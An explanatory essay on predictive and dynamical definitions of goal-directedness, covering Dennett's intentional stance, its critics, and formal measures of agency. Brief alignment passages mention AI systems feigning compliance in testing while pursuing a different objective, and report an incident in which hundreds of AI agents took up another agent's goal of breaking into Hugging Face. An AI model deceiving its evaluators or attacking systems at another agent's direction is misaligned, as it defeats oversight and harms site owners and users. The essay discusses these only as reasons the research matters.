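# Predictive and dynamical definitions of goal-directedness

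## What the two kinds of definition say

Goal-directedness is whatever property makes it correct to say that a system pursues an outcome. People attribute it to one another, to animals, to chess programs and sometimes to plants. Biologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have tried to define it precisely enough that two people examining the same system would agree on how goal-directed it is. Many of their definitions are either predictive or dynamical. Predictive definitions tie a system's goals to how an observer explains its behaviour. Dynamical definitions tie them to the state the system ends up in and how hard it is to stop the system from getting there.

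Two simple systems show the difference. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns a boiler on when the room is colder than 20°C and off when it is warmer. A ball on the side of a valley rolls down, then back and forth across the bottom until it comes to rest at the lowest point. Someone who says that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20°C, or that the ball wants to get to the bottom, could mean either of two things.

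The remark might mean that the best way to explain the thing's behavior is to suppose that it has a goal. This is false for the ball, because Newtonian mechanics gives its position at every moment, while a wish to reach the bottom gives only its resting place. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the same point about a falling stone. Anyone who thinks the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which physics explains directly. The paper treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

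The remark might instead mean that the system returns to the same state after a disturbance. If someone pushes the ball back up the slope, it rolls down again. If someone opens a window, the room cools, the boiler comes on, and the temperature returns to 20°C once the window is shut. In this sense the remark is true of both systems, and it would be true even if nobody had ever tried to explain either of them.

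### The two definitions

Under a predictive definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that some observer can predict or explain its behaviour well by attributing a goal to it. Under a dynamical definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that its state converges on the same outcomes from many starting states and after disturbances.

Predictive definitions descend from the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends this strategy as a test of what it is to have beliefs. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give a recent formal version in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where a variable in a causal model is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it is optimising something.

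On the dynamical side, Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". An attractor is a set of states into which a system settles, and a system is far from equilibrium when a continuing flow of energy keeps it from running down. Heylighen includes the energy condition to exclude a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl, which he thinks does not show what people intuitively mean by goal-directedness. The condition also excludes the lifelike patterns that hold themselves together in Lenia, a computer simulation. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) objects that these patterns meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness and merely lack an explicit energy variable. Dynamical definitions therefore disagree about the ball, since the plain definition above has no energy condition and counts the ball as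 goal-directed.

Both definitions make goal-directedness a matter of degree. A thermostat can have a little of it and a person a great deal.

### The thermostat in formal terms

A thermostat can illustrate most of the vocabulary that the two families use. A *state* describes the system at one moment, in whatever variables the analyst has picked, such as the room's temperature, whether the boiler is on, and perhaps the position of the dial. A *trajectory* is the record of what happens over time. For Orseau and colleagues, it consists of the system's inputs and outputs, which for a thermostat are the temperature readings and the signals that switch the boiler on or off. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) also includes the states of the world that the system cannot observe.

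A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action after each history of observations. In a working thermostat's policy, every probability is zero or one, while a thermostat with a sticky relay has some probabilities in between. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number representing how much a supposed agent wants it. For the thermostat, it could be minus the number of degrees between the room's temperature and 20°C. An observer proposes these numbers, which are not stored in any part of the thermostat, and then checks whether the policy looks like one that would make them large.

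The dynamical family needs other terms. The *target set* is the small set of states on which the system converges, such as those in which the room is between 19.5°C and 20.5°C. The *basin of attraction* is the larger set of starting states from which the system gets there. Requiring the basin to be larger than the target set excludes objects such as a book, which stays wherever its owner puts it and converges on nothing. The edges of a basin can be in unexpected places. A boiler cannot cool anything, so a room at 28°C returns to 20°C only by leaking heat to the outdoors, which happens on a January night but not in a heatwave. A *perturbation* is a change imposed on the system's state or surroundings while it runs, such as the open window.

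Levine describes a perturbation in which the thermostat's output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Each drop in temperature then makes the thermostat call for more heat, which runs the air conditioner and chills the room further. If the wiring counts as part of the state, this change pushes the system out of its basin, and it no longer converges. Under the predictive definition, the result depends on which beliefs the observer attributes to the thermostat. The hypothesis that it wants 20°C and knows what it controls now fails badly, but the hypothesis that it wants 20°C and believes it controls a heater still predicts every click of the switch. An observer who attributes a goal must also attribute beliefs, and can often keep the goal by adjusting the beliefs.

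### How to score a prediction

Predictive definitions also need a measure of how well a hypothesis predicts, usually *log-probability*. Each time the system acts, the hypothesis scores the logarithm (here, the natural logarithm) of the probability it gave to that action. The score is zero if the probability was 1, and the lower the probability, the further the score falls below zero. Levine uses the same quantity with its sign reversed and calls it surprise. The logarithm is convenient because the probabilities of successive actions multiply, so their logarithms add up along a trajectory.

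Suppose that the thermostat with the sticky relay switches correctly on 80 occasions out of 100. The hypothesis that it switches at random, like a tossed coin, scores log 0.5 on every occasion, or −0.69. The hypothesis that it pursues 20°C but slips one time in five scores on average

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures for a mouse that heads towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The gap of 0.19 adds up to about 19 over the hundred occasions, so the thermostat's record is about 200 million times more probable under the goal hypothesis than under coin-tossing.

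The score depends on how often the observer expects the thermostat to make mistakes. An observer who assumes that it pursues 20°C flawlessly gives every mistake a probability of zero, so a single mistake sends the score to minus infinity. A fair test therefore has to allow for agents that pursue a goal but are not very good at achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence that an agent with the given utility function could have.

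The choice of rival hypothesis matters as much, because coin-tossing is easy to beat. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal hypothesis with a *device* hypothesis, which describes the system directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs, with no goal. For the sticky thermostat, the device hypothesis would be "heat below 20°C, and slip one time in five". It gives every action exactly the same probability as the goal hypothesis does, so the two scores are identical. More data from the same thermostat would not separate them, so something other than data must break the tie. One proposal from Orseau and colleagues is to give shorter descriptions a higher prior probability, but this barely helps for a thermostat.

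### Three things that "observer-relative" can mean

Orseau and colleagues say outright that whether a system is an agent is observer-relative. Many others use this term or a similar one, and using it can conflate three claims of very different strength.

The mildest is that the definition mentions an observer. Many ordinary words are defined this way. Handwriting is legible if readers can make it out, but they can't choose whether a particular page is legible. Dennett holds that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, while the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) likewise treats descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs as an optional perspective. People have long disagreed about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or only behave, in some ways, as if they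 were. The paper works out what it means for a system to behave as if it were an agent, and leaves open whether a true agent needs something more.

A stronger claim is that the verdict changes with the observer's choices. Orseau and colleagues hold this view, since on their account the verdict depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the most general version of the claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that someone must fix a *frame* before anyone can say whether a system is an agent. A frame has four parts: a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals count as meaningful, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They imagine a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20°C. One observer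 may credit it with the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, while an observer who accepts only goals that make a system respond to its input will credit it with none.

A definition can have this kind of dependence without mentioning an observer. The dynamical definition doesn't mention one, but somebody had to decide that the thermostat's wiring was part of its state, and the verdict on the air conditioner depended on that decision. The answer varies with the frame, but there is still one right answer within each frame. For example, a passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track.

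The strongest claim is that there is no fact of the matter about whether a system has a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) comes close to this claim when it describes the intentional stance as the view that there is no observer-independent truth about this, only how well a model of the system as an agent fits. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. Part of their argument is that goals can be described at any level of generality. A mouse in a maze may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the same record of the thermostat's behavior may fit the goal of 20°C at the sensor and the goal of 20°C throughout the room equally well. But people can be right or wrong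 about whether a given model fits a given system, so a reader could accept much of this argument and conclude only that goal-directedness depends on a frame.

Even if agency depends on a frame, there can still be a fact about whether a system is an agent. Denying this takes a further premise, for instance that no frame is better than any other. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) needs such a premise for its objection that Abel and colleagues' view makes agency a property of a perspective, and so no longer an objective feature of a system. Abel and colleagues partly supply the premise by calling the choice of frame arbitrary, though they also list as an open question which principles for choosing one are defensible. The claim that there is no fact could also be true only in some cases. Dennett accepts it for hard cases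 such as self-deception, where there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes, but rejects it as a general account of belief.

### Why the question matters for AI alignment

People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, often talk about goals. MacDermott and colleagues call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. Levine observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A friendly goal is not enough, Levine adds, because a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address will set the pizza down in traffic. Levine agrees with those who say that only the operator has goals when the software is a calculator or compiler, but finds this view much harder to maintain for AI agents. Levine recounts that in the Hugging Face hacking incident of July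 2026, hundreds of agents took up the goal of breaking into the site, and that this goal came from another AI agent, not a human.

Good behaviour in tests does not establish what a system's goals are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that a capable system with the wrong objective may still look helpful and compliant, because behaving well serves that objective for now. Good behaviour is weaker evidence about the goals of more capable systems.

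An *alignment guarantee* is a justified claim that an AI system will behave acceptably over a stated range of situations, including untested ones. A heating engineer gives a similar guarantee by promising that a room will stay above 16°C as long as the outdoor temperature is above −15°C and the boiler has fuel. The engineer has not tried every cold night, but relies on the boiler's power and the rate at which the walls lose heat. For an AI system, someone using a predictive definition would have to show that the goal that predicted its behaviour in testing will also predict it elsewhere. Someone using a dynamical definition would have to find the edge of the basin and show that the target set is acceptable to people, since a system can converge just as reliably on a bad outcome.

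## Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the intentional stance over about twenty years. He introduced it in *Intentional Systems* (1971) as a way of playing chess against a computer. *True Believers* turned it into an account of what belief is, and the book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) collected and extended the argument. *Real Patterns* (1991) then explained in what sense the patterns the stance picks out are real. Dennett writes mostly about beliefs, but the theory also covers goals.

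### Three ways to predict a chess computer

An observer can predict a chess computer's next move in three ways. The first, the *physical stance*, is to find out the machine's physical state and apply the laws of physics, following the electricity through the circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour.

Under the *design stance*, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the machine works as its makers intended. Anyone who has the program can step through it to find the move. People predict what alarm clocks will do this way, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives them. The method fails when the machine breaks, so the observer has to go back to physics to predict what an alarm clock will do if it is pumped full of liquid helium.

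By 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their designers to step through. Dennett thought that a human opponent's best hope of predicting a program's move was to work out which move would be most rational, given the rules and the aim of checkmate. This is the *intentional stance*. It is riskier than the design stance because it assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. If the program overlooks certain good moves, the observer will wrongly expect it to play them. The stance also rarely picks out a single move, and Dennett estimates that it usually eliminates about ninety percent of the legal ones.

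### How an intentional prediction works

The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires given those beliefs. For example, suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are there, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive, so the observer predicts that it will go right.

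Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. The observer should assume that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the believer had good reason to trust. For people, the observer attributes basic desires such as survival, food and comfort, along with desires for whatever the person believes will help to satisfy them. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate when the evidence requires it.

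Without such rules, an observer could keep almost any goal by adjusting the beliefs, as with the thermostat wired to an air conditioner. If a man stands under a tree, an observer can infer that he thinks it is raining only by assuming he wants to stay dry, and can infer that he wants to stay dry only by assuming he thinks the tree will shelter him. Dennett breaks this circle by appealing to natural selection. Creatures that have survived must mostly believe truths and want what is good for them, so an observer who knows a creature's needs and surroundings can make a good first guess at its goals. Dennett thinks this would work even for aliens.

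Intentional predictions can also differ from those of rival theories. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner looked for laws that connect stimuli to responses without mentioning beliefs or desires. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. If the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, a law about bodily movements predicts that the mouse will take four steps and jab at empty air. Anyone who thinks that the mouse wants food and believes the bar will provide it expects a fifth step.

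Dennett also has an answer for a behaviourist who rewrites the law in terms of effects, such as the bar going down. Suppose a man has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures, and the experimenter shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads distort how long a line looks. If he had learned to pick whatever is really longer, the illusion would not affect his choice. The intentional prediction is that he will choose the line that looks longer, because he acts on what he believes. Both cases are thought experiments, but few people would doubt Dennett's predictions.

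### Martians and dot patterns

In 1971, Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on an observer needing the stance, people would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

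Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in the world. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, made by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The Martians miss the pattern unless they see that all of these movements count as ordering 500 shares.

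Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to bring a bottle of wine when he comes home with his boss. The human hears this and predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian if it didn't know about beliefs and desires.

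Dennett later proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit record, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, suppose an image has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so that the rows form five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots. Sending the image dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a shorter message would describe the bars and list the exceptions.

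The amount saved depends on the noise. If a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

This comes to about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong and 730 bits if one in four is. If half of the dots are wrong, the list takes all 900 bits and no pattern remains. The formula multiplies the number of dots by the average log-probability score from the thermostat example, with the sign reversed and logarithms in base 2. So a hypothesis that predicts the dots better also compresses them better, and formal versions of the stance rely on this connection.

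To make the connection to beliefs, Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A single rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and the number of its neighbours that are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. Its physics would be fully known, and anyone with enough patience could calculate its future exactly. But an observer who realised that it was playing chess could often predict the next move by asking what a good player would do, without updating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps.

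### When two attributions are equally good

An observer cannot attribute just any belief or desire. Dennett compares the intentional stance with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. An attribution is also wrong if defending it takes too many excuses. For example, an interpreter might say that a woman believes her gun is unloaded, and then see her fire it. The interpreter could claim that she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invent a reason for that mistake.

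Even so, two attributions that conflict can both be good. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their attributions mostly agree, and both men predict her behaviour well. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find a pattern in the other's successes that would improve his own account. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she will not, and she does. Dennett denies that this must settle the matter in Brown's favour. Jones can treat his mistake as one of the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster.

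The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones would bet differently on what Ella will do. He thinks her behaviour may contain two real patterns, with no deeper fact about which one gives her actual beliefs. A close look at her brain just before she acted would have favoured Brown's prediction, but anyone who looked would have switched from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance.

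It is unclear how often this happens. Ella is an invented case, and in 1981 Dennett thought that radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being were a negligible problem in practice. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's analogy with codebreaking, where two unrelated solutions are less likely to both make sense when the coded text is longer.

### The lectern

With enough ingenuity, someone could attribute a goal to any object. Dennett illustrates this problem with the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does.

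Dennett replies that attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that it would stay where it was and chose the belief and desire to fit. As it stands, this reply implies that whether something has beliefs and desires depends on what the observer already knew. Nozick's Martians already know what people will do, so attributing beliefs and desires to people would add no predictive power for them either.

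Dennett could reply better by appealing to compression. "It stays where it is" already describes the lectern's behaviour completely, and adding a belief and a desire only makes the description longer. For the stockbroker, no comparably short description in terms of movements would group together all the ways of ordering the shares. This reply needs a stricter test than the one in *Real Patterns*, which requires only an improvement on the dot-by-dot record. The lectern's supposed desire passes that test, since "it wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a list of its position at every moment. The test excludes the lectern only if a description with a goal must improve on the best description without one. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison with their device hypothesis.

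### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block describes a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and repeats the process. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

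Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly, but his machine is also a problem for the intentional stance. An observer who attributes Aunt Bertha's opinions and wishes to the machine will predict its replies well, with far less work than searching the list would take. Unlike the lectern, the machine seems to pass even the stricter test.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block puts the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences at 10¹⁵, a figure he calls arbitrary. A conversation of a hundred such sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is. Dennett has little patience with such far-fetched cases. In *Get Real* (1994), he asks whether an animal that matched a shark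 atom for atom would be a shark if it were born to a cow, and suggests that a biologist would take the question for a joke.

Block reports that Dennett also proposed an amended definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work required. Block thinks that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He adds that the condition is hard to state, because some version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while human beings might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the behaviourist differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, accounts for its lack of intelligence.

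Block is right that the amendment changes what kind of definition this is. Someone who wants a purely predictive definition of goal-directedness has to accept that the lookup table would have Aunt Bertha's goals. But the case has little bearing on machines that people could build. A real system that converses sensibly for hours can't be storing every possible conversation, so we can already infer something about its internal workings from its behaviour. Dennett similarly says that his apparently shallow test severely constrains how a genuine believer can work.

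### Searle on real and as-if intentionality

The philosopher John Searle objects that the stance confuses having a mind with seeming to have one. *Intentionality* is the way thoughts and desires are about things. Searle distinguishes real intentionality, such as a person's thirst, from as-if intentionality, such as the "thirst" of a dry lawn. Calling the lawn thirsty is only a metaphor, even if it is useful to the gardener. If as-if intentionality were enough, he argues, everything would have a mind, including water that "looks for" the easiest way downhill.

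Dennett gives similar examples. An electrician once told him that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground" but can be tricked into taking a worse path, and this explained how to protect a water pump. Dennett grants that some such attributions are only useful metaphors, or worse. But he refuses to begin by separating the systems that really have beliefs from those that people treat as if they did, because he thinks the task would never end or would end in an arbitrary ruling. In an earlier essay, he argued that the choice of word makes no difference to the calculation, since an opponent who credits a chess computer with "belief-analogues" will predict the same moves as one who credits it with beliefs.

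Dennett argues that the difference between a simple thermostat and a system with real representations is one of degree, with no single moment at which one becomes the other. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its internal states to heat. If engineers gave it a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel, each addition would make it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm, and more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of that room.

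This doesn't refute Searle, who can say that the engineers have only built a more elaborate system that behaves as if it had beliefs. The disagreement matters a great deal for whether a machine understands or feels anything, but Dennett deliberately set consciousness aside when he defined intentional systems. It matters less for predicting what the machine will do, since a chess program that only behaves as if it wanted to win will still take an undefended queen.

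### The stance in AI alignment

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, alignment researcher Adam Shimi calls the intentional stance his favoured approach to goal-directedness. He argues that people who worry about goal-directed AI have a range of behaviours in mind, such as pursuing subgoals that would help with almost any final goal. A definition should therefore make clear which behaviours those are. Even a definition based on internal structure would have to pick structures that produce certain behaviours.

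Shimi denies that this is behaviourism, because Dennett does attribute beliefs and desires, on the basis of behaviour and circumstances. Shimi also thinks that researchers should not ignore a system's internal structure, since examining it is probably the only practical way to find out what the system will do. On this view, internal structure is evidence about goal-directedness, whereas Block holds that internal processing is part of what makes behaviour intelligent.

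A commenter asked Shimi about deception, since a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to behave in a goal-directed way to achieve anything, but he was not sure that people could detect the deception. His reply is little help to a developer who has to decide before then whether to release the system.

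Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, objects that the stance yields predictions only if the observer already knows which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about one another and about familiar machines, but they may not know it about a neural network with a trillion parameters. Dennett uses natural selection to narrow down the possible goals, which doesn't work for a neural network because it has a history of training rather than survival. Shimi suggests asking which beliefs a system would be justified in holding, given its training data and learning algorithm. Goals are harder to identify this way, because many different goals can lead to the behaviour that training rewards.

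A defender of the intentional stance could answer that goals are usually simple, so there are far fewer candidate goals than possible behaviours. But the observer would then need a way to measure simplicity and weigh it against predictive success, and Dennett gives no formula for either.

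## Measures built on prediction

Orseau and colleagues, and later MacDermott and colleagues, turned the intentional stance into formulas that a computer can evaluate. The first measure compares predictions based on a goal with those of the device hypothesis, while the second compares them only with chance. A system can therefore be a clear non-agent on the first measure and get the maximum score on the second.

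### The agent-or-device classifier

Orseau and colleagues consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each time step. An observer records the trajectory and wants to know the probability that the system is an agent.

The observer starts with the devices. Each device *d* is a rule that gives a probability to every possible next output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. The observer gives each device a prior weight *w*(*d*), with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of their predictions:

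*D* = Σ *w*(*d*) × P(outputs | inputs, *d*).

This is the probability that the observer would give to the recorded outputs if the system were a device of some unknown kind.

Next come the agents. For each candidate utility function *u*, the observer works out which actions would be best at every step, given how the environment works. To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. The observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, so the formula averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose that exactly one of four moves is best at each of *T* steps, and the system takes it *k* times. The average is then

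1 / [(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*) × 3^(*T* − *k*)],

where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* steps were the good ones. A second weighted average, this time over goals, gives the probability of the outputs if the system were an agent with some unknown goal:

*A* = Σ *w*(*u*) × P(outputs | inputs, *u*).

The observer treats "agent" and "device" as equally likely at the start, so Bayes' rule gives

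P(agent | trajectory) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The answer depends partly on the weights and on which devices the observer includes.

For example, suppose a system walks ten steps in a straight line to one of four balloons. Each step is the only best move towards that balloon, and the other three balloons are in the opposite direction. The agent average is about 1/4 × 1/11, or 1/44. A simple device average first gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. After *n* steps in the same direction, it gives another such step a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4). Multiplying these probabilities over ten steps gives 1/286. The odds that the system is an agent are therefore 286 to 44, or a probability of 87%. This evidence is fairly weak because "keep going the same way" predicts a straight walk almost as well as a goal does.

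A system can count as an agent on this measure without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. It can be described in a few words as wanting to win at Go, while describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

### The gridworld runs

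Orseau and colleagues tested the classifier on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves, so the runs can test whether the classifier matches human judgement about a route, but not whether it finds a system's real goals. The agent hypotheses had only four goals, one for each balloon. The devices could respond to the kind of cell directly ahead and to the triangle's last move. This gives 24 situations, and more than 10¹⁴ ways to assign a fixed move to each.

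Each result is a negative log-likelihood, the log-probability of the whole route with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The last column converts the difference into odds.

| Route | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
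| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

Guessing each move at random would score log 4, or 1.39, per step, which comes to 34.7 over the circling triangle's whole route. The device average did much better than guessing, and the agent average did slightly worse because running in circles is not a sensible way to reach any balloon.

The inefficient route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon outweighed the detours. A system that only reacts to the cell in front of it is unlikely to get through a long series of corridors to a balloon by luck, even with many wasted steps.

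The final probability compares the two explanations but doesn't show whether either is any good. On the random moves, both hypotheses did worse than guessing, which would have scored 138.6. The classifier still gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, because it assumes that everything is either an agent or a device.

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to a different one. An agent with a single fixed goal scores 92.14 on this route and a device scores 64.49, because much of the route is a very inefficient way to reach either balloon. Those scores make a device about a trillion times more likely than an agent. Orseau and colleagues then allow the agent to switch goals with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent's score improves to 30.30, which makes an agent about 700 trillion times more likely than a device. Even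 then, the classifier assigns high probability to the second goal only after the triangle passes the entrance to the middle corridor, because several balloons are plausible destinations until that point.

If observers could invent a new goal for every move, any route would look purposeful. The formula prevents this by adding a penalty to the score for each change of goal. With four goals, a change at step 50 adds log 51 + log 4, or about 5.3. Guessing four moves at random adds only slightly more, so a change of goal is worth assuming only if the new goal correctly predicts several moves in a row.

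### Mistakes and candidate goals

The agents in these runs make mistakes at random, but real agents usually don't. A weak chess player overlooks a trap six moves deep far more often than an undefended queen. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to walk through a grid to a goal square, and some grids contained a key that opened nothing. In the runs with a key, the model reached the goal 98.9% of the time but picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed random mistakes would miss this. A better hypothesis would be that the model is going to the goal square but is also slightly attracted to keys.

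The experimenters also chose the four candidate goals by hand, which would be impossible for a system whose goals nobody knows. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* avoids this by drawing goals at random. It compares two ways of producing a policy. One way is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random, and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is

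*G* = P(policy | random reward function) / P(policy | random choice).

A policy scores highly if it is the kind that optimisation tends to produce, whatever the reward. The experiments used small environments with ten states and four actions, and a classifier trained to tell optimised policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy would ever stay in the same state forever, which optimised policies did less often.

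The paper extends the idea to Meta's language model Llama 2 7B by fine-tuning copies of it on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token and others from a single random token. The single token stood in for a *sparse* reward, one that a system receives in only a few states and so has to plan ahead to reach. A classifier could tell these copies apart from their internal activations, even when the copies had trained on a second set of problems. This is weak evidence about goals because the paper assumes that learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed.

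### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG starts from a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities that connect them. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The variables are the position of the cheese, the direction the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The observer then adds a utility function as a hypothesis, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

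A utility function alone doesn't predict how often the mouse will succeed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that a mouse could achieve. For each one, they take the policy that achieves it with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most unpredictable one. They do this to avoid assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80% of the time by always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60% of the time on the right. The maximum entropy policy succeeds 80% of the time on each side, because a preference for one side would be an extra assumption.

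The score is the predictive advantage over chance of whichever maximum entropy policy predicts the real one best:

MEG = max over *m* of E[Σ (log *m*(action | observation) − log(1/*n*))].

Here *m* ranges over the maximum entropy policies for the utility function, *n* is the number of available actions, and the sum is over all the system's decisions. E is the average over what the system actually encounters and does, so the score covers only those situations.

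For the mouse, every maximum entropy policy has the form

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. A mouse with β = 0 picks a direction at random, and a mouse with infinite β always goes to the cheese. If the real mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best fit is β = log 2, since 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The gap over chance is then the same as for the sticky thermostat, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − log 0.5 = 0.69. The score falls quickly as the mouse gets less reliable, and a mouse that succeeds 60% of the time scores only 0.02.

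MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has several desirable properties. One is that multiplying every utility by the same nonzero number, or adding a constant, doesn't change the score. This matters because the size of the numbers is arbitrary. The earlier method they adapted, which infers goals from behaviour, lacks this property if someone simply inserts a utility function into it. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average log-probability would be −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, and −0.018 with utilities of +2 and −2, so the mouse would seem keener on the cheese just because the observer had written down bigger numbers. MEG fits β separately for each utility function, so doubling the utilities halves β and leaves the prediction unchanged.

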